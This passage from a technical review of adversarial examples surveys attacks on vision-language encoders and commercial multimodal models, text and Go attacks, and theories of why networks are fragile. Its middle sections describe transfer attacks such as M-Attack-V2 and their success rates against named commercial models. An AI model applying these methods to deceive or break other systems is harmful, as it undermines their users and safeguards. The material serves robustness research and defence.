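An attacker can fool a vision-language model by attacking only its encoder, without using the language model. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, did this to four open models whose encoders contain 1.6% to 18% of their parameters. The method is the latent attack of Kos and colleagues, applied to a different kind of encoder. With a perturbation budget of about 13/255 and 50 steps, the models gave 93% to 99.8% of the altered pictures a description with a different meaning,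 as judged by a language model.

The targeted version, which tried to give a picture the same encoding as another picture chosen at random, succeeded 41% of the time on Granite-Vision and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. The low rate on Phi may reflect a stalled search rather than the high robustness that Zini and colleagues attribute to the model, because quadrupling the budget did not raise the rate and the untargeted attack worked on Phi at least 93% of the time. With 10,000 steps, Malik's team made the ordinary LLaVA model produce chosen captions almost every time.

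Malik and colleagues also tested whether a better encoder would solve the problem. They built LLaVA models with different encoders, applied the stronger attack (8/255), and averaged the results over two captioning and four question-answering datasets.

| Version of LLaVA | Captions, no attack | Captions, attacked | Questions, no attack | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP encoder | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
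| CLIP encoder made more robust but kept close to the original | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Encoder adversarially trained on web pictures and captions | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| The same encoder, with adversarial training of the other parts | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

Most of the gain in robustness came from changing the encoder. When the team kept the ordinary encoder and adversarially trained the other parts, both scores under attack were still zero, and the caption score without an attack fell to 54.8. The language model apparently cannot recover information that the encoder loses under attack.

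These attacks, like those on latent diffusion models, mostly exploit a known weakness of image encoders, so they add little independent evidence that adversarial examples affect networks that don't process images.

### Attacks on commercial models

The makers of commercial models do not publish their encoders, so an attacker has to compute the perturbation on public ones. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which alters a picture so that several public encoders encode parts of it similarly to a target picture. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

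M-Attack works less well on some newer models. It uses a different random crop of the picture at each step, and Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that the gradients from successive crops pointed in almost unrelated directions, even when the crops overlapped heavily. Their version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients over ten crops per step, which cancels much of the variation specific to each crop. It also uses a few similar pictures alongside the target.

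The table shows success rates from their test of different budgets, which used 100 pairs of pictures.

| Model | M-Attack, 16/255 | M-Attack-V2, 4/255 | M-Attack-V2, 8/255 | M-Attack-V2, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 13% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 20% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 19% | 49% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 20% | 69% | 94% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 57% | 98% | 100% |

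In a separate comparison with a perturbation limit of 16/255, the new attack succeeded 97% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 85% for M-Attack. The new attack's success rate on GPT-6 Luna was 76% in this comparison but 58% in another test, so differences of several points mean little. On 1,000 pairs, its success rates on the three GPT-6 models ranged from 52% to 61%.

An attack counts as successful here if GPT-6.1 Sol judged the model's description similar enough to the target picture. A stricter measure requires the description to match every keyword that people had chosen for the target. By that measure, the attack's success rate in the main comparison was 20% against GPT-6 Astra and 48% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. The attack often moves a description towards the target without making it match every detail.

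Zhao and colleagues also asked people to sort 50 pictures into altered and unaltered. The participants spotted 42% of the altered pictures at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255, and they recognised at least 93% of the unaltered ones. Many of the changes are visible to someone looking for them, but the pictures still count as adversarial examples if people would describe their content the same way.

The GPT-6 models resist the older attack, M-Attack, better than their predecessors did. It succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-5 and 40% on GPT-6 Astra, although different judges scored the two results. Part of that apparent gain disappeared once the attack improved, as happened with many classifier defences. When Zhao's team computed the perturbation on two additional public models, success on GPT-6 Astra rose from 60% to 73% in the main comparison. None of these attackers had access to the commercial models'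 gradients, so the rates are lower bounds on what a white-box attacker could achieve.

### Why many image attacks do not transfer

Despite these high success rates, image attacks often do not transfer between vision-language models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* and found that images optimised to defeat one model's safety training seldom worked on another unless the two were very similar.

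Transfer can also be weak when the attacker only wants a wrong description. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, computed perturbations on CLIP and tested them on other models. Seven earlier attacks succeeded 18% to 46% of the time on LLaVA and 13% to 32% on InternVL3. Their own attack, which concentrates the perturbation on the objects named in a caption, reached 55% and 41%. It reached 82% on GPT-5.4 when they used three public encoders instead of one and randomly transformed the picture during the search. The attack's limit of 8/255 applies to the average change over the picture, so some pixels may change by much more.

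Zhang and colleagues suggest that transfer is poor because models rely on different parts of an image. They marked the 20% of image patches that mattered most to each model, then divided the number marked for both models by the number marked for at least one. The result was 0.11 for LLaVA and the CLIP encoder on which they computed most perturbations. Two random selections would also give 0.11, since they would share about 4% of all patches and together cover 36%. By this measure, the patches that mattered to the two models overlapped no more than they would by chance, so a perturbation concentrated on what matters to one model can easily miss what matters to the other.

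A mathematical argument in Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offers another explanation. Suppose two networks compute exactly the same function but store information differently inside. The first computes w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation. The second rotates that representation and applies the reverse rotation when it produces its output. Any change to the input x affects both networks equally, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly. But if an attacker adds the same vector directly to both internal representations, the effect on the second network depends on the rotation. For the best attack on the first network, the ratio of the two effects averages zero over random rotations, with a standard deviation of

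1/√H

where H is the number of internal dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.016. An attack that moves the first network's output by 1 would typically move the second's by less than 0.02, and half the time in the wrong direction.

The team found a similar difference in ten image classifiers with the same architecture but different random seeds. Perturbations of the input transferred well, while perturbations of internal layers mostly did not. They found little transfer between language models when they changed the vectors that represent words rather than the words themselves.

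Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture acts on a language model much like a change to its internal representation, because the picture arrives as vectors rather than words. Their theorem does not establish this analogy. The attacker still changes pixels, which every model receives, and the attacks of Zhao and colleagues do transfer. Whether an attack transfers may depend more on the attacker's goal. Public and commercial encoders probably learn similar descriptions of what pictures show, so a perturbation that makes an image resemble another picture to several encoders may do the same to a new one. A perturbation meant to produce a particular response from the language model also depends on how that model uses the encoding. On current evidence, some attacks on vision-language models transfer, but perturbations that fool one model do not transfer in general.

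### What changes when the input is text

The number of characters or tokens an attacker changes in a text is a poor measure of how much its meaning changes. Adding "not" to "The film was good" reverses the review, so a classifier that changes its answer is right. Replacing a dozen words with synonyms might not change the meaning in any way that matters. Someone therefore has to check whether the correct answer is still the same for the altered text.

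The search is harder too. A language model begins by looking up an embedding, a vector of numbers, for each token. The loss has a gradient g with respect to that embedding, but the attacker cannot move it a little in the best direction, because nearly all the vectors in between correspond to no token. Replacing token a with token b changes the loss by approximately

g · (e_b − e_a)

where e_a and e_b are their embeddings. This is a linear estimate over a large jump, so it is often wrong, and the attacker has to run the model to check. Trying every combination is not practical either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text of 20 tokens has about a million possible single replacements and about 475 billion possible pairs of replacements.

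These difficulties increase the computation the search needs, but they do not prevent it. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked language models that they had trained as classifiers, for example to recognise spam. Their attacks mostly added tokens to the end of a message and left the original words unchanged. A person would still recognise the spam, so these examples satisfy the part of the definition about human judgement. However, the change is easy to see, because the added tokens often look like gibberish.

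The models came from two families and ranged from roughly ten million to 14 billion parameters. Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Giving the attacker more computation steadily raised the success rate, with no clear plateau.

Adversarial training helped models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to learn to resist attacks, but each example took more computation to process, so they used more computation overall for the same gain. Howe and colleagues found that attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did at every size tested. The trend suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage as adversarially trained models grow, but this is an extrapolation, like the predicted ceiling for image classifiers.

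The study provides evidence that adversarial examples exist for text classifiers if the attacker may add a few visible tokens. It also provides evidence that attackers can find them, though the search takes more trial and error than the few dozen gradient steps used on an image. Larger models may still make fewer mistakes on normal text, so accuracy on normal text is no guide to accuracy under attack.

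Optimised text can also defeat the safety training of language models. The term "adversarial example" fits these attacks only loosely. It usually means a harmless input altered in a way that leaves the correct answer unchanged, and these attacks often have no such original input.

### Two extra stones on a Go board

Go programs such as KataGo combine a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. With enough search, KataGo plays far better than any human. Its input is a board on which each point is black, white or empty, so an attacker again cannot make tiny changes to it.

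Lan, Zhang and colleagues found a close equivalent of adversarial examples in Go in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022). They added one or two stones that changed neither the best move nor who was winning, and looked for positions where the program then made an obvious mistake. In 58% of a set of AlphaGo Zero self-play games, adding two stones was enough to make KataGo play a losing move. Amateur players agreed that the move was clearly inferior in 90% of the examples they reviewed.

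These positions fit the definition of adversarial examples well, since the change is small and people can check that the right answer is the same. They are evidence that adversarial examples exist for game-playing networks. However, KataGo ran only 50 simulations of possible continuations per move, far fewer than in serious play, so this result does not show that it would make the same mistakes at full strength.

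### Opponents that beat KataGo

The better-known attack on KataGo, from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), instead used a second program trained only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This program could query KataGo's network while choosing its moves, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

The attacker is not a strong Go player. Its main strategy is to let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones around a small group, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer prevent the capture. Searching further ahead made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. Strong human players learned the strategy and used it to beat KataGo without computer help.

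The positions in this attack on KataGo count as adversarial examples only under a broad definition like that of Gilmer and colleagues. The attacker starts from no particular position and makes dozens of moves, limited only by the rules of the game, to lead KataGo into positions that would hardly ever arise in normal play. This is like creating a new image instead of slightly altering an existing one. The failure still resembles an adversarial example in that a normally excellent program misses a right answer that a competent person can see.

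The attack therefore supports only a weak form of the claim that adversarial examples exist. It shows that play can reach positions where KataGo fails badly, but not that ordinary positions are close to ones where it fails. It also provides little evidence about gradient search, because the attacker learned from the results of many games rather than from gradients with respect to the board position.

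### Three defences that failed

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences for Go programs by training a new attacker against each one. Go seems like an easy setting for a defence because the rules are fixed and the programs are already superhuman.

| Defence | Win rate of the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on hand-made positions that contain the ring attack | 91% |
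| Nine rounds of training KataGo and an attacker against each other in turn | 81% |
| Replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, trained from scratch | 78% |

Some of the defended programs resisted the attacks they had trained on, but none withstood a new attacker. Testing with adaptive attacks is therefore as important in Go as it is for image classifiers. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring strategy.

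The most direct evidence about architecture comes from the vision transformer, which had no convolutional layers and did not start from KataGo's weights. A new attacker could still exploit it, so this weakness, like adversarial examples in images, does not require convolution.

The evidence that the attack transfers between Go programs is mixed. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' attacker won only a few per cent of its games against two other strong programs. Human players could adapt the ring strategy to beat other programs, so the general idea transferred better than the exact moves. The ring's success against several programs suggests a shared cause, perhaps that such shapes are rare in the games a program plays against itself. That would be a gap in the training data, which is a different cause from thousands of small pixel changes adding up in a nearly linear network.

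## Explanations and how general each one is

Researchers have proposed linearity and gaps in the training data as causes of adversarial examples, but they have also proposed explanations based on the shape of the data, the network before training, and what the network learns. Each explanation applies only where its assumptions hold, and they may not hold for encoders, likelihoods or language models.

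### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. The data lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. PGD still found errors when it could move only along the sphere, where the correct label stays the same. On the inner sphere, a point was on average 0.18 from the nearest error. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

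They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier. If it gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ again converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in ten million raises it only to 0.23.

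The limit is low because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. A classifier's errors are farthest from other points when they form a cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches to within 0.10 of the equator, so most points are near its edge.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and the networks' errors were almost as far from typical points as the limit allows. For this dataset, adversarial examples follow from the small number of errors that remain, and it is still unknown why the networks make any errors.

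Networks need not have adversarial examples. In one of the three designs, the hidden units square their inputs, so the boundary between the classes is an ellipsoid, Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1. The network is perfect if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. With unlimited training data, all of them fell in this range, and the network had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, most of the coefficients were wrong, although 20 million random tests again showed no errors. A random point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so the errors in the coefficients average out, but an attacker can shift the length towards the coordinates with the worst coefficients. When a network that started with perfect coefficients was trained further, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, because training lowers the average loss and can raise the loss on rare points in doing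 so.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust classifier for concentric spheres. The classifier links any two points closer than a threshold. Two random points on a sphere of radius 1 are almost always about 1.41 apart, while a point on the outer sphere is at least 1.6 from nearly every other point. With a threshold between these distances, the inner points all link to one another and the outer points stay isolated, even if a point changes slightly.

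Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images but lies 6.59 away from a typical image. A convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average. The geometry of the data would therefore allow a network about as accurate as this one to be far more robust. Adversarial training also makes image classifiers more robust without reducing their ordinary errors, which the sphere result rules out for networks already at its limit. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), concludes that the sphere result probably does not by itself explain practical adversarial examples.

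### A limit for any classifier of generated images

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the sphere with a more realistic assumption. Suppose a generator turns a latent code of d Gaussian numbers into an image, and moving the code by some distance never moves the image by more than L times that distance. Take any classifier that gives no single label to more than half of the images. The share of images whose label changes under some perturbation of size η or less is then at least

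1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η² / 2L²)

This is 83% for η = 2L and 98.6% for η = 3L. Whether 2L is small depends on the size of the images. If they are rescaled to be as long on average as their codes, their typical norm is about √d. With L = 1, a perturbation of 2 is then 20% of an image's norm if the code has 100 numbers, but only 2% if it has 10,000. So a smooth generator with many latent dimensions guarantees that small perturbations can change the label.

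The proof relies on how Gaussian probability spreads. If a set of codes holds half the probability, the codes within a distance of 2 from it hold at least 97.7%. The same reasoning gives a theorem about transfer. If two classifiers disagree on at most 5% of the images, and no label covers more than 45% of them, then for at least 73% of the images, some perturbation of size at most 2L changes both classifiers' answers.

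However, the theorem covers every way of sorting images into classes, including the correct one. If a perturbation turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a classifier is right to change its answer. Fawzi and colleagues accept that if natural images came from a smooth generator with many latent dimensions, small perturbations would fool people too. If people resist such perturbations, natural images do not come from a generator like that.

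The measured limits were also loose. For a generator trained on SVHN, the theorem guarantees that for a quarter of the images, a perturbation of at most 36% of the typical norm changes the label. For three ordinary networks, 0.4% to 1.4% was enough. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 10%, but 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained network. Something other than this limit must explain why the networks failed at much smaller perturbations.

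The result can be stronger for generators than for classifiers, because it needs no smoothness assumption for changes to the latent code. Suppose 1% of a GAN's codes, each with 512 numbers, produce a defective image. Then at least half of all codes lie within a distance of 2.33 of a defective one, while two random codes are about 32 apart. None of the GAN studies above tested for failures this close to ordinary codes. The theorem implies that such failures exist for any generator with this failure rate, but not that gradient search would find them.

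### How far real classifiers are from the limit

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, removed the problem of changing labels by using a generator that takes the class as an input. Moving the latent code then changes the picture but not its correct label. If a classifier gets at least a share α of each class wrong, its robust accuracy at an L2 budget of ε can be at most about

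1 − Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations back into a share. With a 5% error rate and a budget equal to L, the limit is 1 − Φ(−1.64 + 1), or 74%.

They generated training and test images with two GANs, one imitating MNIST and the other ten ImageNet classes, and shrank the ImageNet pictures to 32 × 32 pixels. They then trained robust classifiers on these images and attacked them with PGD. The table compares the best robust accuracy with the limit for classifiers of about the same ordinary accuracy.

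| Generated images | L2 budget | Best robust accuracy | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 94.8% | 98.2% |
| MNIST | 2 | 83.5% | 97.8% |
| MNIST | 3 | 58.9% | 97.2% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 1 | 68.5% | 83.5% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 2 | 49.1% | 81.8% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 3 | 27.8% | 80.0% |

The gap is probably not an artefact of how they calculated the limit. They estimated L by sampling, which tends to underestimate it, and a higher L would raise the limit. PGD may also have missed some adversarial examples, so the true robust accuracy could be lower than the table shows. But the limit may be unreachable, since a sharper theorem might give a lower one.

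To check the limit, Zhang and colleagues searched for adversarial examples that the generator could produce. The classifiers resisted these much better than unrestricted perturbations, and on ImageNet images they came close to the limit. They also proved that this kind of robustness can in principle be achieved against all perturbations, so a result near the limit would mean that the limit is nearly correct. But the search was difficult, and a poor search would make the classifiers look more robust than they are.

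The earlier theorem of Fawzi and colleagues gave no useful limit for perturbation budgets below 3 when applied to an ordinary GAN trained on MNIST. Geometry may explain why an imperfect classifier can't be perfectly robust, but in these tests it accounts for only a small part of the measured weakness.

### Networks with random weights

A second group of theorems makes almost no assumptions about the data. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) studied networks of rectified linear units with random Gaussian weights, where each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that for almost every such network and any fixed input x with d values, following the gradient over a distance of roughly ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, changes the sign of the output.

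Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, extended this to two-layer networks with more hidden units than inputs, and needed only one gradient step. Their argument uses three quantities. If the input has norm √d:

- The output is about 1 in size, because the hidden units' random contributions mostly cancel.
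- The gradient also has a length of about 1.
- The gradient barely changes within any distance much smaller than √d.

A step of length 1 along the gradient therefore changes the output by about 1, enough to reverse its sign. For an input with as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, the norm √d is about 55, so the step is about 2% of the norm. The theorem fixes the step size only up to a constant, so the true figure could be several times larger. This is a provable case of the linearity argument. For rectified linear units, a step in a single fixed direction also reverses the sign for nearly every input, which resembles the universal perturbations researchers have found for trained image classifiers.

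Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved a similar result for deeper networks if the depth is fixed and no layer is extremely narrow compared with the others. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers other activation functions. The result does not hold for random networks whose depth grows fast enough with the size of the input, because they compute an almost constant function, so small changes to the input do not change their answer.

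Like the attacks on untrained copies of CaffeNet, these results show that the sensitivity can be present without training, though they do not concern adversarial examples in the strict sense. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay linear enough to fail for the same reason. In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham scaled images of digits to a norm of 28 and trained networks to separate odd from even. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent changed the answer by moving the image a few units. This fits the prediction, but adversarially trained networks can resist a single gradient step, so training can at least partly remove the weakness.

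The theorems cover a network with one output, while an encoder has many. They can be roughly extended by assuming that an encoder is nearly linear and that its k outputs respond to different directions in the input. An attacker who wants to replace the whole code must then change every output, which takes a perturbation about √k times as large as changing one. Kos and colleagues used codes of 50 numbers on MNIST and 1,024 on SVHN, so √k is about 7 and 32. Their latent attack needed 1.7 and 8.5 times the perturbation of Carlini and Wagner's classifier attack. The extension correctly predicts that encoders need larger perturbations and that the ratio grows with the length of the code, but the ratios it predicts are about four times too large. These two comparisons are only weak support because the datasets and networks differ.

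In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) attribute adversarial vulnerability to the usual practice of training all layers together. They trained one layer at a time, pulling images of the same class together and pushing different classes apart, and these networks resisted attack better. Their main tests used only random noise and FGSM, on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images, so stronger attacks might remove much of the advantage. The random-network theorems also show that untrained networks are similarly sensitive.

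### Features that predict the label but break easily

A third explanation is that networks fail because they use real patterns in the data that people ignore. Under this explanation, the classifier may be using its evidence as well as possible, whereas in the spheres problem an adversarial example comes from a mistake in the classifier's boundary.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an exact example with two labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of d weak features is a Gaussian number with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1. If d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, a single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The mean of that average is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so its sign matches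 the label 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 moves the average of the weak features from +0.03 to −0.03 when the label is +1. The classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps 95% accuracy, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

No classifier for these data can be both highly accurate and robust. To exceed 95% accuracy, a classifier has to follow the weak features when they contradict the strong one, and the attack makes them contradict it on inputs where the strong feature is right. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The explanation also predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between accurate classifiers trained on separate samples, since all of them have to rely on the same weak features.

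Even a generative classifier with exactly correct likelihoods fails in this example. The weak features contribute 18 nats on average to the log-likelihood gap between the labels, and the attack reverses that contribution. The strong feature contributes only about 3 nats, which is too little to make up for it. The nested-shell counterexample for generative classifiers, by contrast, required a slightly wrong model.

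### The relabelling experiment

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another label, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly until a trained network calls it a cat.
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
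4. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new network on the result.
5. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

When the labels were chosen at random, the new network classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible content of the altered images is unrelated to these labels, so the network must have learned from the perturbations. In a harder version, every image received the label that follows its own in the list of classes. A network that learned only the visible content would then give every test image the label after the correct one and score close to zero, but the network scored 33.4%. At least some adversarial perturbations therefore contain patterns that help to classify unaltered images.

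Removing the fragile patterns from the training set is harder. Ilyas and colleagues also built a set of images from the features of an adversarially trained network. In the replication, an ordinary network trained on these images kept 42.2% accuracy under attack at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the original images. At 8/255, the first network's accuracy fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues suggest that the new network rebuilt fragile features from the supposedly robust images.

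### Adversarial examples without such features

Crawford and colleagues argue that there is a second type of adversarial example, which they call a bug. A bug exploits a flaw in one particular trained network and uses no predictive pattern. They reasoned that a perturbation that uses predictive patterns should also affect other copies of the network, so they trained four more copies of each network from different random seeds. They measured how much each perturbation changed the copies' average output, on a scale where 1 is the usual difference between real images of the two classes. The table shows the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10.

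| Training | Budget | Robust accuracy | Attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

The same mechanism could still produce a low score at a small budget. Some images lie close to the attacked network's boundary but farther from the copies' boundaries. A tiny change to a real pattern could then change the attacked network's answer and barely affect the copies. The 64.3% at 1/255 may therefore include many weak versions of the usual attack.

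The team found better evidence by using Nakkiran's 2019 method to make perturbations designed not to affect the copies. New networks trained on relabelled images with these perturbations scored 11.3% and 7.8% on ordinary images, about the same as guessing. Random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes restored the original label for 85.7% of images with these perturbations, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples.

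The team also used sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low under small changes. At 1/255, this raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and lowered the share of low-scoring attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. At 5/255, robust accuracy was 0.7% with or without it. The method worked against one kind of attack and not the other, which suggests that the two have at least partly different causes. But at the standard budget for CIFAR-10, nearly all successful attacks on the ordinary network also affected its copies, as the fragile-features explanation predicts.

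### Do the same perturbations affect people?

If fragile patterns are part of natural images, people might respond to them slightly. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues showed people pictures for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two labels. Perturbations designed to fool a group of convolutional networks made people choose the wrong label more often, while the same perturbations turned upside down had much less effect. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues let people look at two altered versions of a picture for as long as they liked and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, although neither showed a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. These are small biases in forced choices, whereas networks make confident mistakes. The results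 suggest that some of the patterns are in the images themselves, but they do not show that human vision has adversarial examples of the usual kind.

### More features than dimensions

Stevinson and colleagues blame superposition, in which a network fits more features into a layer than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, and each direction has length 1, the network reads feature j as

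aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

with the sum running over the other features. The sum is interference. It would be zero if all the directions were at right angles.

Suppose a network has four inputs, each giving the evidence for one class, and has to identify the class with the most evidence. It stores the four values as a two-dimensional vector, and its score for each class is the vector's component in that class's direction.

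| Class | Direction | Evidence | Change | Evidence after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | −0.08 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.70 | +0.08 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | 0.10 | +0.08 | 0.18 | −0.90 | −0.74 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | 0.10 | −0.08 | 0.02 | −0.60 | −0.76 |

The network subtracts the evidence for class 3 from the evidence for class 1, and the evidence for class 4 from the evidence for class 2. The stored vector is therefore (1 − 0.1, 0.7 − 0.1), or (0.90, 0.60), and the network correctly picks class 1. The attack changes the vector to (0.74, 0.76), and the network picks class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence.

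The attacker gains by changing the inputs for classes 3 and 4, which should not affect the choice between classes 1 and 2. The gap between the scores for classes 1 and 2 starts at 0.30, and all four changes narrow it, so changing each input by more than 0.075 is enough to make class 2 win. With four dimensions and the four directions at right angles, the scores would equal the evidence, and only the changes to the inputs for classes 1 and 2 would matter. The attacker would then have to change each input by more than 0.15, which would give class 2 more evidence than class 1, so the network's answer would be correct and it would have no adversarial examples.

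Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on a task of this kind, with 6 to 90 classes and a third as many dimensions. They compared the perturbations that PGD found with the best ones according to the theory. The average cosine similarity was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions give about zero. When they gave a network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

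The data determined how similarly the networks arranged their features, and so how often perturbations transferred. Perturbations transferred 5% of the time when the inputs were unrelated, 33% when each class tended to appear with one other class, and 98% when all the classes followed one overall pattern of co-occurrence.

### How much superposition explains in image classifiers

The same team inserted a narrow layer before the final scores of vision transformers. They used the overlap between class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect all the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

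Interference between classes therefore explains attacks on heavily compressed networks well, but explains attacks on less compressed ones poorly. The two-dimensional CIFAR-10 network was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy on unaltered images against 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. Networks can also compress their features without a narrow layer. When the team used stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the networks used fewer of their 384 dimensions and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Overlap between the classes explained little at the weakest setting, yet an ordinary vision transformer can still be easy to fool. Other causes must matter there, possibly including interference in earlier layers, which these tests did not examine.

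Stevinson and colleagues suggest that superposition and linearity could work together. A nearly linear network would let gradient search succeed, and the overlap between features would determine which directions the search finds. They do not claim that superposition is necessary.

### Which explanations extend beyond classifiers

The explanations extend to other networks to very different degrees.

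| Explanation | Encoders | Likelihoods | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-dimensional geometry | Only where a reconstruction is clearly right or wrong | Only for a detector with a fixed cut-off | Not in these versions, which need continuous distances |
| Near-linear random networks | Roughly, with larger perturbations | No theorem here | Could apply to the word vectors, not to the choice of words |
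| Predictive but fragile features | Not for VAEs, which train without labels | Yes, for classifiers built from likelihoods | Possible, but the experiments used images |
| Superposition | Plausible, since codes compress images | Not needed | Expected, but untested |

The fragile-features explanation may cover CLIP's encoder, which learns from captions, but not a VAE's. If superposition is the cause in VAEs, a longer code should make the encoder harder to steer, all else being equal, but Stevinson and colleagues tested only classifiers. Ill-conditioned layers explain only why some attacks on autoencoders stall.

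Adversarial attacks on likelihoods are the clearest problem for superposition as a common cause. The linear flow that Pope and colleagues analysed maps each image to a code of the same size, so features don't have to be packed together. Yet the likelihood still falls enormously after a small change in a direction where the data hardly vary. This is closer to the fragile-features explanation, because the flow accurately captures how little real images vary in that direction.

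Superposition looks like the best candidate explanation for adversarial examples in text. Llama 3 8B, an open language model, represents more than 128,000 tokens with vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the tokens' directions must overlap. But nobody has yet shown that successful attacks on text follow the predicted pattern of interference. KataGo's ring weakness does not obviously fit any of the four explanations.

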